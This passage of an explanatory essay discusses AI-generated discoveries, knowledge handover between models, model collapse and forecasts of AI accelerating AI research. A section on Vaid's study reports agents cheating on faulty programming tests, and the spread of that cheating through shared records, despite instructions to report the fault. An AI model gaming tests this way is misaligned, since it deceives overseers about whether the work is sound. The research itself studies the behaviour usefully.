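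This partly fits the view that language models are cultural technologies, since Farrell and colleagues expected them to reveal connections between fields. But a library can hold every theorem used in the proof and still lack the proof itself. Someone or something had to find how to combine the theorems, and no mathematician had done so in more than 160 years.

An earlier result suggests that Claude can also supply new ideas. In August, Anthropic asked a research version of Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis. It didn't succeed then, but Anthropic reported that, as a by-product, Claude had raised mathematicians' lower bound for the share of zeros on Riemann's line from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that failed before organising about 60 subordinate agents to continue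 the work. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea", which the result seemed to provide. Anthropic said at the time that it didn't expect these techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis.

No one has yet followed the November proof from beginning to end. It came as 17 million lines of code, which is probably more Lean than humans have ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Five days later, a team at Anthropic working with Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, checked both versions and has begun a guide for human readers. The guide's 22 November draft still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove in ordinary mathematical language.

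### Waves, quantum fields and lattices

OpenAI released two major proofs on 26 October. One settles the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models found the proof on 18 October and formalized it in Lean the next day. Human mathematicians had posed the problem and worked out what would follow from a solution, including two other central conjectures. One of these is the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room is needed to turn a needle. The new proof settles it in every dimension, whereas mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

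The other concerns Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had used the theory for decades without a proof that its quantum version is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. OpenAI's AI supplied one for the pure form of the theory, and a committee of five outside experts accepted it in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). The committee also said the proof rests on earlier human work that OpenAI had not properly credited. Proving that the quantum theory exists is half of a famous prize problem, and the other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November.

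Most of these discoveries did not need the months of expert guidance that Alpöge gave Claude. OpenAI released 377 results in October, and according to the Quanta Magazine report that Torres summarises, most of them came from a single prompt.

On 30 November, Anthropic published results on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some modern encryption depends on the difficulty of finding short routes between these points. An internal Claude model found a quantum algorithm that solves certain such problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows much more slowly than exponential time. In 1,024 dimensions, an exponential method might take 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, while a quasi-polynomial one might take around 2¹⁰⁰. The algorithm works only on lattices with extra structure, which cryptographers had introduced to make encryption faster. They had already found weaker quantum attacks on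 some of these lattices.

Lean has checked the proofs, and a panel of cryptographers has assessed whether the algorithm threatens real systems. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (Cryptography Incident Review Group, 2026), the panel found that the algorithm doesn't break the current American standards, though it expects the attack to improve.

All four results go beyond what any person knew, though they start from problems, definitions and theorems people had built up. In a comment that appears in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes building better AI.

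### Judging ideas without a verifier

Much human knowledge concerns things that nobody can test definitively. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Steven Byrnes gives the examples of law, running a business and working out how to deploy advanced AI safely, and argues that progress in these areas depends on discernment. Developers hope that a model trained on checkable problems will also reason better about other problems. In early 2025, Byrnes thought this had worked to some extent for new problems in science and engineering, but he had heard that the same models were no better at poetry, and perhaps slightly worse.

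Two tests from 2026 measure research judgment more directly. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same separate coding agent ran every experiment, which separated the choice of experiments from programming skill. They also recruited 24 human experts. Compared with the best human attempt at each problem, Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently.

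Jaffe and Sherburn found that models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. That is an eightfold increase over nine months, so the best models at the start were probably less than a third as efficient as the best human attempts. Choosing a good experiment means judging an idea before any result is available, and the improvement is strong evidence that this kind of discernment isn't a fixed weakness of language models.

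But the model in TasteVal also received results as it went along, so it could change direction if an experiment failed. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave models no such feedback. It had them choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research and compared their choices with experts' labels for 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the labels 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and an estimated 77 per cent for humans. In November, Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models, and two scored near chance and one below it.

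With only 92 pairs, luck would often move a guesser's score five points from 50 per cent in either direction, and sometimes ten. The 60 per cent score is therefore barely distinguishable from guessing, though the human score is too high to be luck. A score slightly below 50 per cent doesn't mean a model's judgement is worse than random.

Agreement with experts is also an imperfect measure, because the experts could be wrong. If the models judged perfectly, a score of 60 per cent would mean that the experts had chosen the worse proposal in 40 per cent of pairs. That is possible in a young field, where few of the proposals have been carried out, but a simpler explanation is that the models judge poorly.

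The contrast between the two tests suggests that models' discernment is improving fastest where experiments eventually show which choices were good. Developers can train models on those outcomes, but for safety proposals they may have only people's opinions to train on. The newer models in Wang's test were much better at mathematics and programming than their predecessors. If discernment came automatically with those abilities, their scores should have risen, although a test of this size could easily miss an improvement of a few points.

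## Whether knowledge made by AI passes from model to model

A discovery adds to a culture only if others can learn it and build on it. Anyone can download the proofs of 2026, but most of what AIs work out is less famous, such as the cause of a bug or a setting that makes a program faster. The next model may have to work these things out again.

One model's knowledge can reach another in several ways. Developers can train a new model on an older one's output, as in distillation, where a model, usually a smaller one, learns to imitate a stronger one. Agents can leave notes, or skill files with instructions for a recurring task, for later agents to read. Code and Lean proofs are more reliable than notes because a computer can run or check them, which often reveals a copying mistake at once. AI results also appear in published papers, which later models can look up and developers can add to training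 sets.

### After the chat ends

In 2023 Jan Kulveit suggested a test in which you explain something new to GPT-4, then open a new chat window and check whether it has retained the information. It hadn't, whereas a person usually would. Two years later Karpathy made the same complaint to Patel: "You can't just tell them something and they'll remember it".

Much has changed since then, mostly outside the models' weights. Agents now write summaries when their working memory fills up, and some keep libraries from one task to the next. *FLEX* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that store lessons from their successes and failures in a library that other agents can inherit. *AgentFactory* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead saves working solutions as Python programs, because written advice doesn't guarantee that the next agent can repeat the task efficiently.

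In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) built 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules to measure how much a written handover preserves. Each world's rules fit into 300 characters. One of the models tested reached the goal in 96 per cent of attempts when it had the rules and in less than 1 per cent when it didn't. Liu then compared one agent that played eight rounds and remembered everything with a chain of eight agents that each played one round and received only a 300-character note from the agent before. The layout changed every round, so only the rules were worth passing on.

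The chains did accumulate knowledge, but slowly. With all six models, eight agents in a row got only about as far as the single agent had after two and a half to four rounds. Liu found out why by changing what the agents and the writers of the notes could read. These are the results for one OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, in the ten worlds where it lost most:

| What each new agent received | Average score out of 5 |
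|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one round | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length by a writer who could read the record of every round | 3.47 |
| The full record | 4.29 |
| No handover: one agent played every round | 4.24 |

Most of the loss came from writing summaries of summaries, and none came from replacing the agent. Asking for better notes hardly helped. A rule that takes several rounds to work out never gets into the notes, because no writer has seen enough to recognise it. Across all the worlds, 89 per cent of the facts that were right in one of this model's notes were also right in the next, but only 14 per cent of the facts missing from one note appeared in the next.

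Keeping the full record is an easy remedy, at least until it becomes too long for a model to read. The worlds were tiny, so the loss in real work could be larger or smaller. Liu also cites an experiment in which chains of people playing video games learned about as fast as individuals with unlimited attempts, though their games didn't change between players.

### How rare knowledge disappears

Training a new model on text that earlier models wrote puts their knowledge into its weights, but it can also destroy knowledge. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues call this "model collapse" in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). Over successive generations, models first lose rare content and eventually produce text that barely resembles the original.

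Suppose 99 texts about manioc say only to boil it, and one says to grate and soak it first. A model learns these proportions exactly and writes 100 new texts, which become the next model's entire training set. The chance that none of them mentions grating is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. The advice is then lost permanently, because later models have nothing to copy it from. If it survives, it faces a similar risk in the next round. The chance that it has vanished is about 73 per cent after five rounds and 84 per cent after ten.

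A larger collection doesn't help if only one text contains the advice. With a million texts, the chance of losing it in the first round is still 37 per cent. Advice that appears in ten texts is almost certain to survive that round. New knowledge is especially likely to be lost, because every discovery starts out rare.

Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of small language models, each on the previous one's continuations of Wikipedia articles. When they gave the ninth generation a passage about medieval church towers, it wrote about jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they mixed in 10 per cent of the original text at each generation, the models got only slightly worse.

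The main reply is that developers keep their old text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained small models on simple children's stories. Error kept rising when each new model learned only from its predecessor's stories, but stayed the same or fell when it learned from all the stories so far, including the originals. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote those originals, so the experiment tested whether models could preserve their starting material, not human writing in particular. When the researchers used pictures of faces instead, keeping the old data slowed the decline but didn't stop it.

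Gerstgrasser and colleagues also worked out the effect mathematically for a simple statistical model. If new data replace the old, every round adds the same amount of error, say 1 unit. If all the data stay in the training set, round *i* adds only 1/*i*² units, and the total never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. A third option, replacing the old data with a growing synthetic set, falls between these and adds 1/*i* units.

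| | Error after 10 rounds | Error after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the old data | 10 | 100 |
| Replace them with a growing synthetic set | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Keep everything | 1.5 | 1.6 |

In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) trained a simple word-prediction model on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, then trained 12 generations of successors. Successors trained only on model output kept 20 per cent of the rarer words. This rose to 49 per cent when a tenth of each training set was fresh human text, and to 86 per cent when half was. The successors kept all of the rarer words when no old text was thrown away.

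Developers can therefore largely avoid collapse, at least in training. *RAG Collapse* (2026) reports that models' answers can also collapse when they look up documents they wrote themselves, so shared notes need some protection too. Keeping old text prevents losses, but it doesn't ensure that later models learn anything new.

### Carrying the weights forward

Developers could also train a new model starting from the old one's weights. Le tested this with facts about where 2,000 fictional people lived. In each of ten generations, 30 per cent of the training text was fresh and the previous model had written the rest. Some models started from the same pretrained network in every generation, while others started from the previous model's weights.

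| | Correct answers if facts never changed | Correct answers if 40 per cent of facts changed each generation | Outdated answers in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started afresh | 19 per cent | 12 per cent | 8 per cent |
| Inherited weights | 65 per cent | 28 per cent | 21 per cent |

The models that inherited weights had accumulated knowledge. When the facts stayed fixed, they beat models trained from scratch on entirely fresh text, which got 55 per cent right. But they also retained more outdated facts. In a separate experiment with recent research abstracts, inheriting weights made models worse at predicting rare words, and they were still getting worse after ten generations. These models were small, but the results suggest that continual learning would create new problems as well as solving the one Kulveit described.

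### What a check can preserve

Checking a model's output before training on it can improve the model as well as prevent collapse. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits. After 40 more rounds of training on its own output, filtered by an outside verifier, its digits looked about as good as those of a generator trained on 60,000 real ones. The improvement came from the knowledge built into the verifier. Yi and colleagues proved for a simple statistical model that repeated filtering eventually makes the learner converge on that knowledge, so a biased verifier can undo some of the early gains. Human raters may have such a bias, but a proof checker has none about whether a proof is valid.

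The check also has to test the right thing. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, retrained four code-writing models for five rounds on programs the models had written themselves. All four got worse whichever check was used. One model, Qwen2.5-Coder, solved 37.2 per cent of problems on a programming test at the start. By the end it solved 4.3 per cent without any review, 9.8 per cent if its training programs had to compile, and 12.2 per cent if it chose the programs it rated highest. A program can compile and still give the wrong answer, so these results don't show what a full set of tests would have achieved. Self-review failed most clearly when a model's ratings of its own programs went up while the programs got worse.

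Filtering for plausible text is especially bad for discoveries, because a surprising new result would be among the first things the filter removed. In one of Le's experiments, models kept only 5 per cent of their rarer words when trained on the half of their predecessor's output to which the predecessor had assigned the highest probability, compared with 57 per cent when trained on a random half.

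### Models that learn from one another

In *The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (Zhuang, 2025), four small models worked on mathematics and science problems together. Each proposed solutions independently, and a solution entered the shared memory only if all the other models approved it. The models then trained on the stored solutions and began another round. Their average score on four tests rose from 41.5 to 54.8 per cent. When Zhuang removed the approval step, the average fell to 37.8 per cent, below the starting score. Removing the shared memory or the training on stored solutions also lowered the final average by several points.

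Peer review may have worked better here than self-review did for Song's models because different models make different mistakes. The problems also had definite answers, which makes agreement a better sign that a solution is right. The group still scored below much larger models on most of the tests, so the experiment shows that small models can improve together, but not that they can add to what humans know.

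Earlier models were poor at using one another's discoveries. In *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models*, Nisioti, Risi and colleagues (2024) had six GPT-3.5 agents play Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine items to make new ones, such as fire and water to make steam. The agents could see what their neighbours had made, but were slow to make it themselves. Groups that worked in pairs and occasionally exchanged visits made more items than groups in constant contact, as Derex and Mesoudi's account of human groups would predict, but only after the researchers gave every agent its neighbours' discoveries automatically.

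*GlossoGen* (2026) describes agents that developed new languages and taught some of them to weaker models that couldn't have built them alone. Unlike the trained bumblebees, these agents had invented what they passed on, though that still falls short of repeatedly improving it. In 2024, Jonathan Cook and colleagues found that generations of reinforcement-learning agents that learned from their predecessors outperformed agents that spent the same total time learning alone.

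The behaviour a group of agents passes on depends partly on the underlying model. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) summarises an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, in which agents played a game about giving to others. After each of ten generations, the most successful half survived and advised the newcomers. Cooperation rose among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those based on GPT-4o. The design couldn't rule out that the models were simply drifting towards strategies they already favoured.

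### Bad habits spread too

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. In the main experiments, which used an OpenAI model, 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone, compared with 94 per cent of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record. When Vaid checked the code in an early experiment, every cheating agent had written its own cheat, so the agents had picked up the idea rather than just copied the text.

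Rejecting cheats only partly protected against further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 per cent of the agents that then saw one still cheated. A warning from an honest agent was much more effective if it came before the cheat was marked as accepted. In that case 20 per cent of agents cheated, compared with 82 per cent when the cheat had already been accepted.

The habit of cheating lasted within a conversation but mostly disappeared when a new agent took over from written notes. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents cheated again if they had seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32 per cent of those that hadn't. When a new agent had only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2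 per cent of the others. But all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their next problem.

One model, Claude Opus 5.5, resisted completely, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Good training can apparently prevent cheating from spreading this way, but testing agents one at a time may not reveal which models are vulnerable. The agents' weights never changed, so a group's behaviour can get worse even if each model is exactly as its developers tested it. Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat would do lasting harm if it entered a shared memory or a training set.

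### Learning from AlphaGo and AlphaZero

AI knowledge can also pass through people. Lisa Schut and colleagues looked inside AlphaZero for chess ideas that human games didn't contain. They kept only the ideas they could teach to another neural network, which also tested whether knowledge could pass between AIs. Then they showed four leading grandmasters positions that illustrated the ideas, along with AlphaZero's moves. Afterwards, all four found more of AlphaZero's moves in new positions than they had before. They evidently learned something, though four players are too few to measure the effect well.

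Go provides evidence on a much larger scale. A 2023 study by Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a superhuman program to judge the quality of 5.8 million moves made by professional players between 1950 and 2021. Play had improved little for decades, then got markedly better after AlphaGo's victory in 2016. Players also made more moves that were new to the game, and these moves were increasingly good. Some of the improvement may come from memorising openings that programs recommend. But human Go now includes ideas that came from machines, and books and commentaries pass them on to new players and to language models.

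People could also contribute less to what AI learns if they rely on it too much. Le models a world in which facts keep changing and people can either find things out for themselves or ask an AI that learns from what people write. If finding out uses up 30 per cent of the answer's value, people keep switching to the AI until it is right only 70 per cent of the time, which leaves them no better off than they were without it. If checking the AI's answer uses up only 5 per cent of its value, and people find out for themselves when the AI is wrong, its accuracy settles at about 93 per cent.

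## Would new knowledge arrive as a jump or as steady growth?

Suppose AIs add to what is known, and later models learn it. The gain would be sudden only if a lot of new knowledge built up unused and a model then became able to use it all at once. How much can build up depends on how fast knowledge grows and how long new knowledge goes unused.

### How much could build up

Simple arithmetic gives a sense of the sizes. It is only an illustration, since nobody has a unit for usable knowledge. If the stock grows by a fraction *g* each year and new knowledge waits *T* years before any model uses it, the stock ends up

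(1 + *g*)^*T*

times as large as the part that models already use.

Suppose AI output adds 5 per cent a year to usable knowledge, and developers train a new model every four months. Then *T* is a third of a year and the result is 1.016, so less than 2 per cent is ever waiting. With other growth rates and longer waits, the stock would reach the following multiples of what models already use:

| Growth of the stock | Four-month wait | One-year wait | Five-year wait |
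|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent a year | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.28 |
| Doubling every year | 1.26 | 2 | 32 |
| Tenfold every year | 2.15 | 10 | 100,000 |

Fast growth makes each step larger but doesn't cause a jump. If the stock of knowledge grew tenfold a year and every new model caught up, each would have about twice as much to draw on as the last, and people would see a very steep but regular climb. A jump happens only if successive models can't use the new knowledge and then one can. The most important assumption is therefore how long the knowledge goes unused, though even a long delay produces only a small jump if the stock grows slowly.

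Most new knowledge probably won't build up for long before models can use it, because a model can look up a paper or a colleague's notes without being retrained. Knowledge that agents discard is lost, so it doesn't build up either.

Old work logs are a more plausible store of untapped knowledge. In Liu's text-based worlds, full records preserved far more than short notes did. A company that kept millions of such records might have a lot of knowledge that its current models can't extract. Much of it would be repetitive, and it would cause a jump only if models suddenly became able to extract it.

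### Pope, Mowshowitz and the word "sharp"

Releasing a store of knowledge increases how much models know, while the human jump, in Pope's account, was a roughly 100,000-fold rise in the rate of learning. He doesn't expect AIs that do AI research to bring a rise of several orders of magnitude. Mowshowitz thinks a takeoff lasting a few years would be sharp enough.

To a large extent they mean different things by "sharp". Suppose AI research suddenly began to make three years of ordinary progress in every year:

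| What "sharp" could mean | Does this case count? |
|---|---|
| People have little time to react | Yes |
| Progress breaks with its earlier trend | Yes, because the speed-up is sudden |
| The rate rises by several orders of magnitude, as it did with human culture | No, it rises by half of one |
| Abilities spread to nearly every field while alignment fails | The speed alone doesn't settle this |

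Mowshowitz cares mainly about how little time people would have. Pope uses "sharp left turn" only for a sudden increase in general ability that also defeats alignment techniques, and he compares its size with the human jump. So both could accept the three-year case and still disagree about whether to call it sharp.

They also disagree about facts, such as whether new abilities would spread beyond the fields where an AI has gathered data. Pope thinks experiments on current systems can reveal the risks in advance, but Mowshowitz objects that this assumes the results will still hold for much stronger systems. Mowshowitz also suggests that many fast copies of a human-level researcher might speed up development by orders of magnitude, even if not all at once. We can roughly check this with economists' models of research.

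### A model of AI improving AI

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) imagine an AI that can replace each researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, which raises research labour 900-fold. They assume that the company gets no additional computing power and that nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe.

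They call everything except computing power "software", including algorithms, training data and the tools around a model. Better software means more research labour, which improves the software further. If *S* is the level of software, their equations reduce to

growth rate of *S* = constant × *S*^(λα − β).

The term λα measures how much extra labour helps. It is below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts (λ) and because research also needs computing power for experiments (α). β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. Everything then depends on the ratio

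*r* = λα/β.

If *r* is above 1, growth accelerates. If it is below 1, progress slows down again after the initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden's middle estimates of 0.5 for α and 0.6 for λ make λα equal to 0.3, which gives the following results if *r* stays fixed:

| Value of *r* | Time each doubling of software takes, compared with the one before | Time after ten doublings, compared with the first |
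|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (their low value) | 37 per cent longer | 23 times as long |
| 1 | The same | The same |
| 1.2 (their median) | 3 per cent shorter | 29 per cent shorter |
| 3.6 (their high value) | 14 per cent shorter | 78 per cent shorter |

Davidson and Houlden derive their median of 1.2 for *r* from Epoch AI's finding that the efficiency of image-recognition systems doubled 1.4 times whenever total research effort doubled. They raise this to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable models, and to 4 to include improvements made after pretraining. Then they lower it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would have no larger machines to invent methods for, and to 1.2 because returns probably worsen over time. If they left out only the first adjustment, the result would be about 0.6, and progress would slow down.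 The value of *r* is therefore a guess, and they give only about a 60 per cent chance that it is above 1.

Davidson and Houlden also estimate the initial speed-up. In a simple version of their model, thinking 30 times as fast makes software progress 30^0.5, or 5.5, times as fast. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies that by 30^0.3, or 2.8, for a total of about 15. Five AI researchers who were asked directly gave answers that imply about 10. Davidson and Houlden use a median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32.

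Finally, software can't improve forever. They put the ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the starting point, partly because they think the AI's training would be about 10,000 times less efficient than human learning. As software nears the ceiling, *r* falls to zero. The results are as follows:

| Progress at the recent pace | Chance that it happens within a year | Chance that it happens within four months |
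|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60 per cent | About 40 per cent |
| At least 10 years | About 20 per cent | About 10 per cent |

Most of the speed in a typical run of this model comes from the initial step. Software now doubles about every three months, by their estimate, so an eightfold speed-up means a doubling every 11 days. If *r* starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is 40 doublings away, *r* drops below 1 after about seven doublings, which take less than 11 weeks. By then, progress is only about 15 per cent faster than it was just after the initial step. Compounding makes a dramatic difference only if *r* starts much higher.

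This favours Pope on the size of the change. Even a 900-fold increase in labour makes software progress only 8 times as fast. That is about 4 times the recent pace of AI progress overall, because Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that pace to software. They think progress averaged over a year could be more than 10 times as fast, but not 30 times, unless someone finds a fundamentally new approach. These estimates also support Mowshowitz's point about time, because three or more years of progress in a single year would leave people little time to react.

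The initial step is sudden because Davidson and Houlden start their model when research is already fully automated. In a variant where automation builds up gradually, they get similar totals, but part of the acceleration comes earlier.

### A breakthrough in learning

A model built on smooth trends can't predict a break in those trends caused by a new kind of AI. In the discussion under Pope's essay, Byrnes suggested that this new kind could be language models that keep improving by thinking, as his locked-up mathematicians do. He pointed to how quickly AlphaZero improved and expected such an advance in language models to help in every field at once.

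Another commenter replied that any large, sudden improvement in algorithms would have the same effect, and saw no reason for this one to arrive all at once, since developers already had crude versions that should improve gradually. But the commenter accepted that takeoff would be extremely fast if an AI suddenly learned as efficiently as a person, with a better memory and about 317,000 years to study. That is how long it would take to read 10 trillion word fragments at one per second.

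Since this exchange in 2023, models have learned a great deal through trial and error. That progress came gradually over many models, as the commenter predicted, but it doesn't rule out a larger jump in how efficiently models learn.

### Limits on experiments and computing power

Davidson and Houlden assume that extra labour can always partly make up for a shortage of computing power. If it can't, automation achieves much less. For example, a research project might take ten days of thinking and ten days of running experiments. An AI that thinks a thousand times as fast would still need just over ten days, so the project would go only about twice as fast.

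To go faster, the AI has to use fewer or smaller experiments. If it needs only half as many, the project takes about five days, a fourfold speed-up. Claude Opus 5.5's efficient use of experiments in TasteVal suggests that AIs can loosen this limit. Human researchers also seem less dependent on computing power than the example implies. In interviews that Davidson and Houlden cite, researchers guessed that having a tenth of the computing power would slow their progress by 40 per cent.

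Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms, whereas Davidson and Houlden expect at least several factors of ten. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that such forecasts rest on weak data and on models that may have the wrong form. It finds some signs, though very uncertain ones, that returns are high enough for acceleration, and recommends targeted experiments. One reply suggests looking directly at the obstacles to automating research, such as AI models' difficulty in learning from few examples or continuing to learn on the job.

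Experts also disagree about automated AI research, the subject of a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research group. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports that some observers expect such automation to accelerate progress rapidly, while others regard it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

### How much AI sped up research in 2026

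The newest measurement comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It used an index that combines many tests of ability to compare progress since October 2025 with progress in the previous year and a half.

The index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the tests give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change. It tentatively guesses that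 AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The tests also mostly have clear answers, so progress on messier work may have sped up less.

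Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger boost to researchers' labour. Software is only one source of progress, so it has to improve about two to three times as fast to double the total. Software research in turn depends on both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the software speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra puts the current figure at roughly 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about 12.

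The same reasoning shows how expensive further acceleration would be. Suppose half of progress comes from growing computing power, which continues at its old pace, and the other half from software. Ignoring the loss of easy ideas, the requirements are:

| Overall progress | Software progress | Research labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | 3 times | 9 times |
| 4 times as fast | 7 times | 49 times |
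| 10 times as fast | 19 times | 361 times |

AIs might supply that much labour, because developers can run more copies and each new model is more capable. Cotra says a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, similarly writes that a naive extrapolation could put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors, less than a year away. But both extrapolations assume that the acceleration will keep compounding, and a single doubling can't establish that.

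Other measures give very different results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Code volume is a poor measure of progress, though, because a programmer with an AI may write a lot of code that wasn't worth writing before. METR (2026) therefore asked people in a May survey about the value of what they produced as well as their speed.

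Controlled trials have become harder to run. In February, METR (2026) reported that its newest trial no longer gave a reliable estimate of the speed-up from AI, largely because many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without it. Developers who benefit most from AI were probably the most likely to stay away, so the trial would understate the speed-up.

The best evidence against a general acceleration also comes from METR (2026), which in August found no appreciable acceleration in the public record of improvements to algorithms. METR found this puzzling because researchers had reported in January that a simple model could beat the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried. But METR (2026) had noted in July that people tend to report such successes and not the failures. Companies may also keep their best improvements secret, so progress could accelerate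 inside Anthropic without showing up in public.

Together, these measurements support a substantial speed-up at one leading company, but its size and how widely it applies are much less certain. They don't show a jump as large as the human one. Doubling the pace of progress makes growth faster, but the pace would have to double about 16 more times to reach the factor of 100,000 that Pope estimated for culture.

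### What would favour a jump or steady growth

Repeating METR's measurement would help show whether the acceleration compounds. If progress in late 2027 is still about twice as fast as in 2024, research has moved to a faster but steady pace. If it is four times as fast and computing power has not grown unusually quickly, compounding becomes much more likely. If it has slowed towards the old pace, that would suggest that easy ideas or experiments are running out.

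Tests of an overhang have to look at what models do with existing knowledge:

| Observation | Favours a jump if | Favours steady growth if |
|---|---|---|
| What successively stronger models learn from the same archive of AI work logs | They learn almost nothing until one learns a great deal | Each learns somewhat more than the last |
| The age of the AI discoveries that a new model puts to use | Many had gone unused for years | Most are a few months old |
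| The fields in which a new model improves | It improves in nearly all of them at once, even without new data or a verifier | It improves mainly where it has new data or a verifier |
| Forecasts based on smaller models | They fail badly for a larger one | They remain accurate |

Companies could run the archive test now if they have kept old logs and several generations of models. They would have to measure partial success as well as finished tasks. They would also have to test often, because a yearly comparison would look the same whether the pace rose a little every month or doubled in a single week.
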